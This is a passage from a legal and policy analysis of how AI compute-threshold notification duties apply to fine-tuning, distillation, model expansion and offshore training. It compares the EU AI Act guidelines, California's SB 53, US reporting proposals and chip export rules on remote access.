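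| Independent company | 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 (25%) | 7.5 × 10^25 | Original developer, for the original only |
| Independent company | 6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 (40%) | 8.4 × 10^25 | Both, each for its own model |

The third row also involves some inference. The guidelines explicitly address a modifier's duty to notify only where the original model already had systemic risk. But once the company is a provider, the Act's ordinary presumption should apply to the model's full 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP.

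In the fourth row, the company adds more compute than the EU threshold without becoming a provider. The Commission knows about the original model but gets no notice of the new training. The Commission defends a proportional test by arguing that training a larger model on the same amount of extra text takes more compute, so a fixed figure would treat large and small models unequally. This is also true of the original training, yet the Act uses a fixed figure there.

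The result can also depend on how the original model's compute is measured. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A broader cumulative total, which includes synthetic data generation, is used to decide whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10^24 of its 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training text. The one-third test would then seem to apply to the remaining 6.6 × 10^24, which gives a threshold of 2.2 × 10^24. The same addition of 2.4 × 10^24 would now make the company a provider, with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 to report.

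If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP. The company in the example would exceed the lower threshold more than 70 times over, so it would count as a provider if it didn't know the original's compute. But it might still not have to send a notice, since it couldn't tell that the total had passed 10^25 FLOP.

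The guidelines refer to "the modification" and give no rule for several modifications. If one company adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP twice, it has used half the original's compute, and the natural reading is that the two amounts are added together. The guidelines are less clear when a different company makes each modification. If every company treated the model it received as the original and added just under a third, eight modifications in a row would multiply the compute almost tenfold. That would require eight independent companies willing to pass on their weights, so this drafting flaw is not a very practical way to avoid notification.

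A company that fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service never holds the weights. The Commission considers control over the weights important, so the original developer may count as the one modifying the model, and the compute would then go towards that developer's total.

### Is a third too high?

The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and expects more to do so as companies put more compute into them. Evidence on post-training suggests that much smaller amounts of added compute can matter.

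Erben and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. They multiplied roughly 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP per example by 16,000 examples per step (an educated guess) and 9,000 steps, which gives 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 for pre-training. Their estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025 trained to reason at length before answering, was about 20%.

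If the other 80% was pre-training, R1's post-training took a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, the same proportion as in the example. An independent company could therefore use the same proportion of compute to turn someone else's base model into a reasoning model and stay below the one-third threshold. Erben and colleagues consider the gains from that 20% disproportionately large, although they caution that R1 is a single case. They also cite a small model whose score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that took about 2% of its original compute. One benchmark can't show that a model has improved in general, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, but a one-third threshold looks too high to catch large gains in particular skills.

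These two estimates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they can't show how leading developers divide compute between stages in late 2026, and most developers don't publish that information. The post-training share matters a good deal for models near a threshold. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training totals 9.1 × 10^24 if post-training is 1% of all its training compute, 1.125 × 10^25 if it is 20%, and 1.8 × 10^25 if it is half. As the share grows, a developer's knowledge that it will cross the EU threshold depends more on its plans for post-training, which may be vaguer than its plans for pre-training.

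In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose a lower cutoff, counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute "in one instance or in the aggregate". This also covers repeated small additions. They wrote the proposal for the American executive order, whose wording on fine-tuning they found unclear.

They derive the figure from a scaling law, an observed relationship between a model's training compute and its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. In the version they use, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.15. Measured loss varies by about 1%, so they treat a 2% fall as the smallest improvement one can be confident about. That requires

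0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

This line would catch the company in the example. But the derivation shows only when an improvement becomes detectable, and a 2% lower loss doesn't necessarily give a model any new ability. The derivation also treats fine-tuning as a continuation of the original training, whereas developers choose fine-tuning data for its effect on particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge an exception, a method that drastically improved performance with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. Their line would work best for catching continued pretraining that a company describes as fine-tuning.

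They have a good reason for not counting everything. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. No authority could do much with a notice for each of them. But almost all of those modifications would presumably fall far below both 15% and a third, so this doesn't help to choose between the two thresholds.

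### California's count

California has no equivalent of the one-third test. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* both confirm that its threshold adds the computation used for later modifications to that of the original run, so a developer that modifies its own model has to count both. If the earlier example is scaled up tenfold, an original run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations and an addition of 2.4 × 10^25 total 1.2 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model.

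California's law doesn't settle the matter for an independent company. The count for the modified model seems to include the original run, whoever carried it out. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person has used or intends to use, and this company has used only 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If the original run counted as the modifier's own, a student who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model on one chip might become a frontier developer. The legislature can hardly have intended that. A court would therefore probably count only the company's own compute, which would leave nobody responsible for the combined total, much as in the EU. California would lose a transparency report and incident reports, but not advance notice of training, which it doesn't require anyway. The legislature foresaw a problem of this kind, and recorded in its findings that models from smaller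 companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, the bill would have covered a fine-tuned model if the original was already covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that added 1.5 × 10^26 operations to an open model trained with 6 × 10^26 would have easily passed that compute threshold, although it would have used only a quarter as much compute as the original. But a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations wouldn't have been covered, so the bill would have missed further training that took it past the threshold for covered models.

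### Distillation and other compute that the EU leaves out

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher (the "parent" in the guidelines). A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. The student reuses none of the teacher's weights, so the rule on reused weights doesn't apply.

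Under paragraph 122, a developer doesn't count the teacher's training in the student's total, but it must count the compute used to generate unpublished training data, including any data it discards. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. A developer could apparently leave out this compute by publishing the data, but that would also give the data to its competitors. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell it from other public text.

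The teacher's computation is hard to count when the teacher belongs to another company. The estimate depends on the teacher's size, and a developer that rents access to a closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has. Erben and colleagues point out that records of the developer's own hardware don't help either, because the computation happens on someone else's machines.

Paragraph 122 also excludes safety testing and other evaluations, the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Excluding evaluations does no harm because they don't make a model more capable. But reward models help make the main model more capable, and a developer could use a lot of compute to train one without adding to the main model's total.

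How much could a developer save through distillation? Pistillo and Villalobos estimate up to about ten times, for distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. Their evidence varies in quality:

- Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model that taught it.
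- In one set of experiments with language models, the best students matched models trained without a teacher while using 60% less compute.
- In kickstarting, where a trained agent teaches a new one that may go on to surpass it, the new agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.
- In reincarnation, where developers reuse earlier agents to train a new one quickly, the saving was 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier agent and two to five times for surpassing it.

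The 60% saving, a factor of 2.5, is the most relevant comparison for a compute threshold because it holds language model performance constant. A student ten times smaller than its teacher may also be less capable, so its size alone doesn't show that ten times less compute gives an equal model. Even a factor of 2.5 would bring the running example down from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

A developer could also train a teacher far above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a model an "incognito" teacher. In the EU, the duty to notify applies to a provider that places a model on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before release. But the Commission says that a model can be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product it offers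 to others. The Commission could make the untested argument that producing the training data for a commercial model is such a process, but it would first have to learn that the teacher exists.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. An authority could regulate every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. This would address the incognito teacher, but it would also cover small groups that train on a leading model's answers, such as the team of six that built Orca. Alternatively, a legislator could divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. Their paper appeared in February 2025, before the EU had said how it would treat distillation. The Commission's guidelines took the opposite approach that July.

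### Growing a model from a smaller one

In model expansion, a developer copies a smaller model's trained parameters into part of a larger network and then trains the whole network. Because part of the network is already trained, the larger model learns faster than one that starts from random weights. Pistillo and Villalobos collect results from experiments, with reported savings of 20 to 76% of training compute. One technique saved 44.7% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. These are small, old models, and the savings may not carry over to the largest ones.

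If a developer expands a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP using another 3 × 10^24, the EU counts both, because the new model reuses the old weights. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, as intended. But if expansion halves the total compute needed for an equally capable model, to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the model stays below the threshold even when all the compute is counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

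There seems to be little reason to give this technique its own threshold. Better data and better network designs also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and a separate threshold for each improvement would be unworkable. Lowering the general threshold from time to time would be simpler. However, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because they think the current one covers too many models for an authority to examine properly.

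### Using more compute after training

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute at inference, when someone uses the model. For example, it might let the model reason for longer, or generate many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

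They would convert the extra compute used per request into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's training total. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer raised that to 10^14, they would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. They concede that heavy inference makes every request more expensive, which may discourage developers from using it to avoid a threshold. They also concede that authorities would struggle to monitor the hundreds of smaller models that could benefit from it.

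Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that a training threshold can capture the sources of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative compute" very broadly. The Commission has since adopted a somewhat broader interpretation that includes reinforcement learning and the generation of private data by a model for its own training, so most inference during training counts. Inference after release does not count, and it would be a poor trigger for advance notice because a developer or its customers can decide how much to use long after training has ended.

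## Does it matter where the run takes place, or whose computers it uses?

A developer can't avoid the EU's notification duty by training abroad, because the duty depends on whether the model reaches the EU market. Under the American reporting proposal of 2024, the duty depended instead on who the developer was. An American company would have had to report a run in its own data centre anywhere in the world, though a subsidiary founded abroad probably wouldn't have. Chinese companies seem to rent computers in other countries, but American lawmakers and lawyers describe this as a way to get access to export-controlled chips, not to avoid notification.

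### Three ways a law can reach a run

A law needs some connection to a training run before it can impose a duty on the developer. That connection can be where the computers are (a territorial link), where the developer is established (a nationality link), or where somebody sells or uses the model (a market link).

Three cases show the difference. A domestic firm might train a model in its own data centre abroad. It might instead set up a subsidiary abroad that rents computers there and trains the model. Or a foreign developer might rent computers inside the regulating country.

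If a law applies based on where the run takes place, it covers only the foreign developer. Officials can enforce such a rule fairly easily, because they can visit the data center and question the company that runs it. But the developer can book its next run in another country.

A law that applies based on a developer's nationality covers domestic firms wherever they train, but not foreign developers. Whether it covers a domestic firm's foreign subsidiary depends on the drafting. A foreign branch is an office of the parent company, but a subsidiary is a separate legal person under the law of the country where the parent founded it. A rule for companies founded under domestic law therefore excludes the foreign subsidiary, unless it also takes the ultimate parent into account or makes the parent responsible for runs it directs.

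With a market link, the law can reach all three developers if they want customers in the country, even if they move their computers elsewhere. But developers normally sell a model after training it, so a rule based on the sale has to specify how it applies to a company that hasn't sold anything yet. The EU AI Act is unclear on this.

### The EU duty follows the model

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market can be subject to the Act wherever the company is established. The European Commission quotes this provision in paragraph 50 of its guidelines. The test does not depend on where the computers are located.

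The developer in the running example must therefore notify the Commission of its run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP whether it trains in Texas, Malaysia or Finland, if it intends to offer the model in the EU. It can't avoid the duty by choosing a different sales channel either. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app or an API, which is an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model. Giving the model away also counts if the developer does so in the course of a commercial activity. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market, so that the Commission has someone to contact.

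Using a foreign subsidiary doesn't change the result. If the subsidiary trains the model on the parent's behalf and the parent sells the model, the parent is the provider. If the subsidiary sells its own model in the EU, the subsidiary is the provider.

But a rule that covers only models placed on the European market also leaves out some training runs inside Europe. An American developer could rent a data centre in Finland, train a model with 10^27 FLOP and sell it only in the United States without having to notify the Commission. A French company that trained in France and sold only in Asia wouldn't have to notify it either. If the worry is that someone could steal the weights, or that staff could misuse the model before release, these runs should concern European authorities as much as any others.

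### Keeping a model off the EU market

A developer's model may reach the EU market even if the developer decides not to sell there, because other companies can build products on it. Paragraph 58 of the Commission's guidelines covers a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which then puts it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the product is on sale there, and normally treats the original developer as the provider.

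Under paragraph 59, the developer can prevent this by excluding the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover products intended for the EU. The company that sells the product there then becomes the provider.

Suppose a Canadian developer trains the example model and licenses it to a Brazilian company, whose translation app goes on sale in Spain. If the licence doesn't mention Europe, the Canadian developer becomes the provider when the app launches. If the licence clearly excludes the EU, the Brazilian company takes on the provider's duties. These presumably include notification, since the model is above the threshold, though this isn't explicit in the guidelines. Either way, the Commission may learn of the model only long after training has ended, and the Brazilian company may not know how much compute the training took.

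An exclusion clause is therefore a lawful way to avoid giving advance notice, but the developer has to give up European customers. The guidelines don't explain what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. An express term in each licence should be enough, but a developer would have trouble relying on it if it wrote the term while helping its licensee prepare a European launch.

### Internal use and research

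A developer could also keep the model for its own staff. But under paragraph 53, the Commission still regards the model as on the market if the company's internal use is "essential" to something it offers to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Using an unreleased model to run a service for European customers would probably meet this test, and so would using it to screen job applicants in Dublin. Letting staff use it only to summarise meetings probably wouldn't.

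A court might not accept the Commission's view. The Act defines making a model available as its "supply" for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company that uses its own model doesn't obviously supply it to anyone. The Commission bases its examples on recital 97, part of the Act's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret the articles, but they can't create duties the articles don't contain. Companies could also argue about the word "essential", for instance by showing that their programmers could have produced the same software without the model.

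The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes in paragraph 13 of its guidelines, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. This exemption has no compute limit, so a company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and only ever studies it apparently has nothing to notify. The exemption presumably stops applying once the company relies on the model for a commercial service, even if nobody outside the company ever sees the model.

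### Is a developer a provider before it has sold anything?

The same definitions make it doubtful that developers of ordinary commercial models must give advance notice. Article 52 puts the duty to notify on the "provider", and Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and "places it on the market". A developer that is still training a model has not yet placed it on the market, and the research exemption seems to apply too because the model is still in development. On a literal reading, the developer does not have to give notice until it releases the model.

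There are good arguments against that reading. Article 52 requires notice once a provider knows that its model will meet the threshold. If only companies with a released model could be providers, advance notice would be required only when a company trained a released model further and expected it to cross the threshold. But Recital 112 explains that providers allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether their model will meet the threshold. It would be strange to explain this if hardly anyone had to report before release.

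Article 54 also supports the broader reading. It requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative before placing its model on the market, so the Act sometimes uses "provider" for a company that hasn't released the model. The Commission does the same when it tells providers to notify based on an estimate made before training.

The broader reading is probably right for a developer that intends to sell the model in the EU. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a company facing a fine could fairly complain that the definition uses "places", not "intends to place". A short amendment would settle the matter.

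Even on the broader reading, the duty depends on the developer's intentions. A developer that really hasn't decided whether to enter the European market can argue that it isn't yet a provider. If it trains from January to March and decides in June to launch in Germany, the Commission gets its notice in June at the earliest, and the developer has avoided advance notice without changing where it trains. This argument would be harder to believe from a company that had released every earlier model in the EU and was already negotiating with European customers.

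### Whom the American proposals covered

The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal based its reporting requirement on nationality, applying it only to "covered U.S. persons". Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) notes that these could be individuals or legal entities, but Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* treats the term as meaning, in practice, an American company.

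An American company training a model in its own data centre abroad would have had to report, since the proposal expressly included foreign branches. A subsidiary founded under foreign law apparently wouldn't have had to. Commerce could still have asked whether the American parent was really conducting the run, for example because its staff in California chose the data, wrote the training code and controlled the weights. The proposal also covered any individual located in the United States, but Commerce is very unlikely to have wanted a single engineer to file the report for a whole company.

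A foreign developer renting computers in the United States would not have had to report its run. But the American owner of the cluster would have had to report the cluster if it was above the proposal's separate threshold for clusters.

Commerce had already drafted a separate rule for foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning basic computing resources rented over a network. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published the draft as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) on 29 January that year. American compute providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The government would also have to be told when a foreign person used these services to train a large AI model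 that could help with malicious cyber activity.

The two proposals would have partly covered each other's gaps. The September proposal would not have applied to an American developer's foreign subsidiary, but the subsidiary would presumably have counted as a foreign customer under the January proposal if it rented from an American compute provider. If it rented from a local company with no American connection, neither proposal would clearly have applied.

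| Case | EU AI Act | US reporting proposal, September 2024 | US cloud proposal, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic firm trains in its own data centre abroad | Firm notifies if it intends the model for the EU market | Firm reports | No report |
| Its foreign subsidiary rents computers abroad | Whichever company is the provider notifies, if it intends the model for the EU market | Apparently no report, unless the parent itself conducts the run | Report if the compute provider is American or resells an American service |
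| Foreign developer rents computers inside the country | Developer notifies if it intends the model for the EU market | No report of the run, but the owner reports a large enough cluster | Report if the compute provider is American or resells an American service |

The January proposal seems never to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted, though that entry relies on a March 2025 copy of the text. The part on AI training was meant to implement Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The part on checking customers' identities comes from a January 2021 order, so Commerce could perhaps still finalize that requirement.

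A more recent bill also suggests that compute providers have no such reporting duty. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026 (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, from the news agency IANS, 2026). It would let compute providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. Congress would have less need for such a bill if Commerce already required providers to report foreign customers' large training runs.

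### Why Chinese companies rent chips abroad

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company can't get round this by buying them through a subsidiary in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply the chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. This requirement dates from November 2023.

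Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the export rules generally didn't control remote access when no controlled item was exported. A data centre in South-East Asia or the Middle East could therefore import the chips and rent them remotely to a customer in China. Freshfields describes a line of business built on such rentals.

American politicians regard it as a loophole. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports concerns that Chinese entities have used offshore data centres to evade the chip controls. Senator McCormick's office (2025) complained that "bad actors" could train AI models on such chips while BIS had no authority to require a licence. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a data centre operator in Singapore, is suspected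 of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

This evidence is stronger on access to chips than on training. Customers can also use rented chips to run finished models, so a rental contract doesn't show that anyone carried out a training run above a compute threshold.

The motive in these accounts is chip export controls, and notification probably has little to do with it. China's main rules on generative AI contain no compute threshold that a developer could avoid by training abroad. The American reporting proposal never took effect, and the EU duty would apply to a model sold in Europe even if the developer trained it in Malaysia. But the practice matters to anyone drafting a notification duty, because it suggests that a developer can use a large cluster in a country where it owns no hardware.

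### The American response

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) would amend the main export control statute. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, it would let the government extend export controls to remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would decide which chips, customers and countries to cover.

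At the end of July the Senate had not yet voted on the bill, according to Freshfields, and an earlier version had stalled there. The think tank IAPS supports the idea but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

Commerce then acted under its existing powers. In November, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule to stop companies getting around the chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

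Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau, or in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule therefore depends on both the customer's nationality and the hardware, and can apply to a Singaporean company's data centre in Malaysia. Because it includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, it also covers the kind of foreign subsidiary that the 2024 reporting proposal apparently missed.

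Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, for which the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second.

At 40% of the threshold speed, the example run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 463 days. A customer who wanted to finish it in three months would need computers with roughly five times the threshold speed. The rule would therefore cover a run of this size on any practical schedule if the customer was Chinese. The 2024 reporting proposal set its cluster threshold more than 130 times higher.

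The rule also adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work between them as one system, so a customer would gain nothing by spreading a run over two connected sites. It covers later changes of use too, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers can't freely switch them to a Chinese one. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

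But this licensing rule applies only to particular customers, so a French developer renting the same computers wouldn't trigger it. The government also learns about chips and customers, but not necessarily what anyone plans to train. The same is true of a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), which requires applicants for certain chip export licences to list remote users from China and seven other places.

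### What makes it hard to move

A developer that wants to relocate a run must first find the hardware. The example run needs about 4,000 connected chips for 87 days, and a larger run needs far more. Renting is quicker than building a data centre, but only if somebody has a suitable cluster free.

American export rules limit where developers can build such clusters. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the transaction. An American developer could therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia, but the government would know about the chips. A developer from elsewhere might need a licence or have to rent from someone who already has the chips.

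These rules also change often, which makes a foreign data centre a risky investment if its main purpose is to avoid a legal duty. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced much wider controls in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce them. Commerce later drafted a rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, then withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The licence requirements for the five countries followed eight months later.

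The weights are easy to move. At two bytes per parameter, the example model's 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The 2025 framework put an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the November 2026 rule removed it. So a developer could train abroad and bring the finished model home with little trouble. But the weights would be just as easy to steal, and in a rented data centre another company's staff control the building and the machines. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model therefore has good reason to be careful about whose data centre it uses.

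A developer would have little reason to move thousands of chips just to avoid writing a notice. The European Commission mainly asks for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. A company that moved to escape the safety duties that come with classification would still have them when it sold the model in Europe, because the EU's rules apply to models sold there wherever they were trained. A rule that covered only training within a country's borders would give developers more reason to leave, especially those that rent computers and can choose a different country for each run.

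## When does a run count as planned?

A developer can also delay notifying authorities by saying it hasn't planned a run yet. How long this works depends on whether the legal duty is based on what the developer knows, plans or intends. The EU duty starts once it becomes known that a model will pass the threshold, and the European Commission expects the developer to estimate this before training. The 2024 American proposal covered plans for the next six months but didn't define what counts as a plan. In California, a developer's intentions count only after training has begun.

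### Knowing, planning and intending

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify once "it becomes known" that its model will meet the condition. The test is how much compute the developer expects to use, whatever it wants. If a developer's own calculation comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it knows that it will pass the 10^25 threshold, even if it would prefer to stay below it. A developer that hopes to train a huge model but has no money for it doesn't know that it will pass the threshold.

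The American proposal in the Federal Register covered a company that "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" a run above the threshold. The six months refer to when the run takes place, but the Commerce Department never explained what makes something a plan. Its introduction to the rule refers interchangeably to companies that "have plans to develop" a model and companies with "the intent to develop" one, but an executive may intend to build a bigger model next year long before anyone has worked out how. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked the department to clarify when "a project or idea" counts as planned.

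The Department of Commerce had a suitable definition available. The proposal defines "knowledge" as American export controls do, but the word doesn't appear in the reporting duty. The definition, which Commerce quoted in a 2004 notice, covers "an awareness of a high probability" that something exists or will happen. Officials can infer such awareness when somebody consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. The export rules have contained this standard since 1996, according to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog.

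The government does use a "reason to know" standard in export control. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip design software over sales to China. The export control agency's part of the settlement relied on what the company had reason to know, including what it knew to be highly probable, and not only on what it actually knew. If Commerce had used the same standard for training runs, a company couldn't have avoided reporting by never writing its plans down. Under the proposal as drafted, the department would have had to show that a plan existed.

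Under California's SB 53, the computing power a company intends to use counts towards the definition of a frontier developer only once the company has "initiated the training" of a model. A company with an approved budget for a run of 10^27 operations therefore isn't a frontier developer on account of that run until training starts.

The reference to intention is still useful. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could otherwise argue that the law didn't apply to it until its run passed that threshold. The words "intends to use" mean that the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to the company from the first day of the run.

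Intention is also narrower than knowledge. A developer that intends to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations but suspects it will overshoot doesn't intend to use 10^26. It would become a frontier developer only when it decided to use that much or passed the threshold.

### How the European Commission reads "becomes known"

Paragraph 31 of the European Commission's guidelines sets a lower standard than the wording of Article 52 suggests. A provider may have to notify before training is complete if it "can reasonably foresee" that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition. The law firm Steptoe similarly describes the duty as covering a model that "is expected to meet" the requirements. A provider can foresee that its model is reasonably likely to meet the condition without knowing that it will, so a provider facing a fine could argue that the Commission has read the Act too broadly.

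Recital 112, on which the Commission relies, concerns only what providers can know "before the training is completed". The Commission goes further and places the estimate at the start of training, reasoning that providers plan and allocate their computers before the large pre-training run. This is a sensible inference, but a court could accept the recital and still find that a particular provider learned only halfway through training that it would have to notify.

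The Commission expects an estimate before the run and monitoring afterwards, so a provider can't claim ignorance because it never did the calculation. But the guidelines don't specify how long before the run the estimate is due, so one provider might make it three months ahead and another the evening before. A provider that had long since settled the number of parameters and tokens but postponed the formal estimate would have a weak case for saying it didn't know the total, since the calculation is a single multiplication.

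### Six points at which a developer learns more

Erben and colleagues divide the development of a model into six points at which the developer becomes more certain of the final compute.

| Point | Timing | What the developer has | Drawback of notice at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate number of parameters, maximum available compute | Very high uncertainty |
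| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of training data, preliminary plan | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, resources committed to the run | Little time for the authority to prepare |
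| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute used | Late for prevention |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final total | Too late for prevention |

Scaling experiments are small training runs that help a developer predict how a much larger one will perform. Erben and colleagues recommend that the provider notify authorities at the next point, when it commits resources to the run. By then the provider can estimate the run's compute with high confidence but hasn't yet used most of it. They argue that this is the earliest practical moment when the provider's knowledge is reasonably certain.

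The provider could also tell the authority the number and type of chips, how efficiently it expects to use them, the assumptions behind its estimate, the shortest and longest durations it has planned for, and the expected completion date. The authority could then roughly check the provider's estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the duration.

These timings are approximate because developers disclose little about how they work, and Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with employees. They also date their preferred point in three ways, which lead to the authority being notified at quite different times. If the provider uses the full two weeks that Article 52 allows, the notice arrives as follows.

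| Where the study gives the timing | Commitment of resources | Latest arrival of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Table of the six points | Days to 2 weeks before training | Up to about two weeks after training starts |
| Text of the summary | 1–3 weeks before | Between a week after the start and a week before it |
| Recommendation in the summary | 3–4 weeks before | One to two weeks before the start |

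The three passages may describe slightly different events. The recommendation refers to when the developer finalises its compute allocation, whereas the table also mentions a finished configuration and training pipeline. A company may well reserve the chips for a run before it settles the last technical details. Under Article 52, the earlier event should be enough if it already shows that total compute will pass the threshold.

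How early a developer can be certain also depends on how far the planned run is from the threshold. Suppose a company is planning its infrastructure a year ahead for a model of about 10^27 FLOP, and its estimate could be wrong by a factor of five. Even the lowest figure, 2 × 10^26, is 20 times the EU threshold, so the company doesn't need scaling experiments to know that it will have to notify. The developer in the running example, at 1.2 × 10^25, can't be sure until much later. A single notification point for everyone would therefore let the largest developers notify months after they knew they had to, although an authority most wants to hear about their models.

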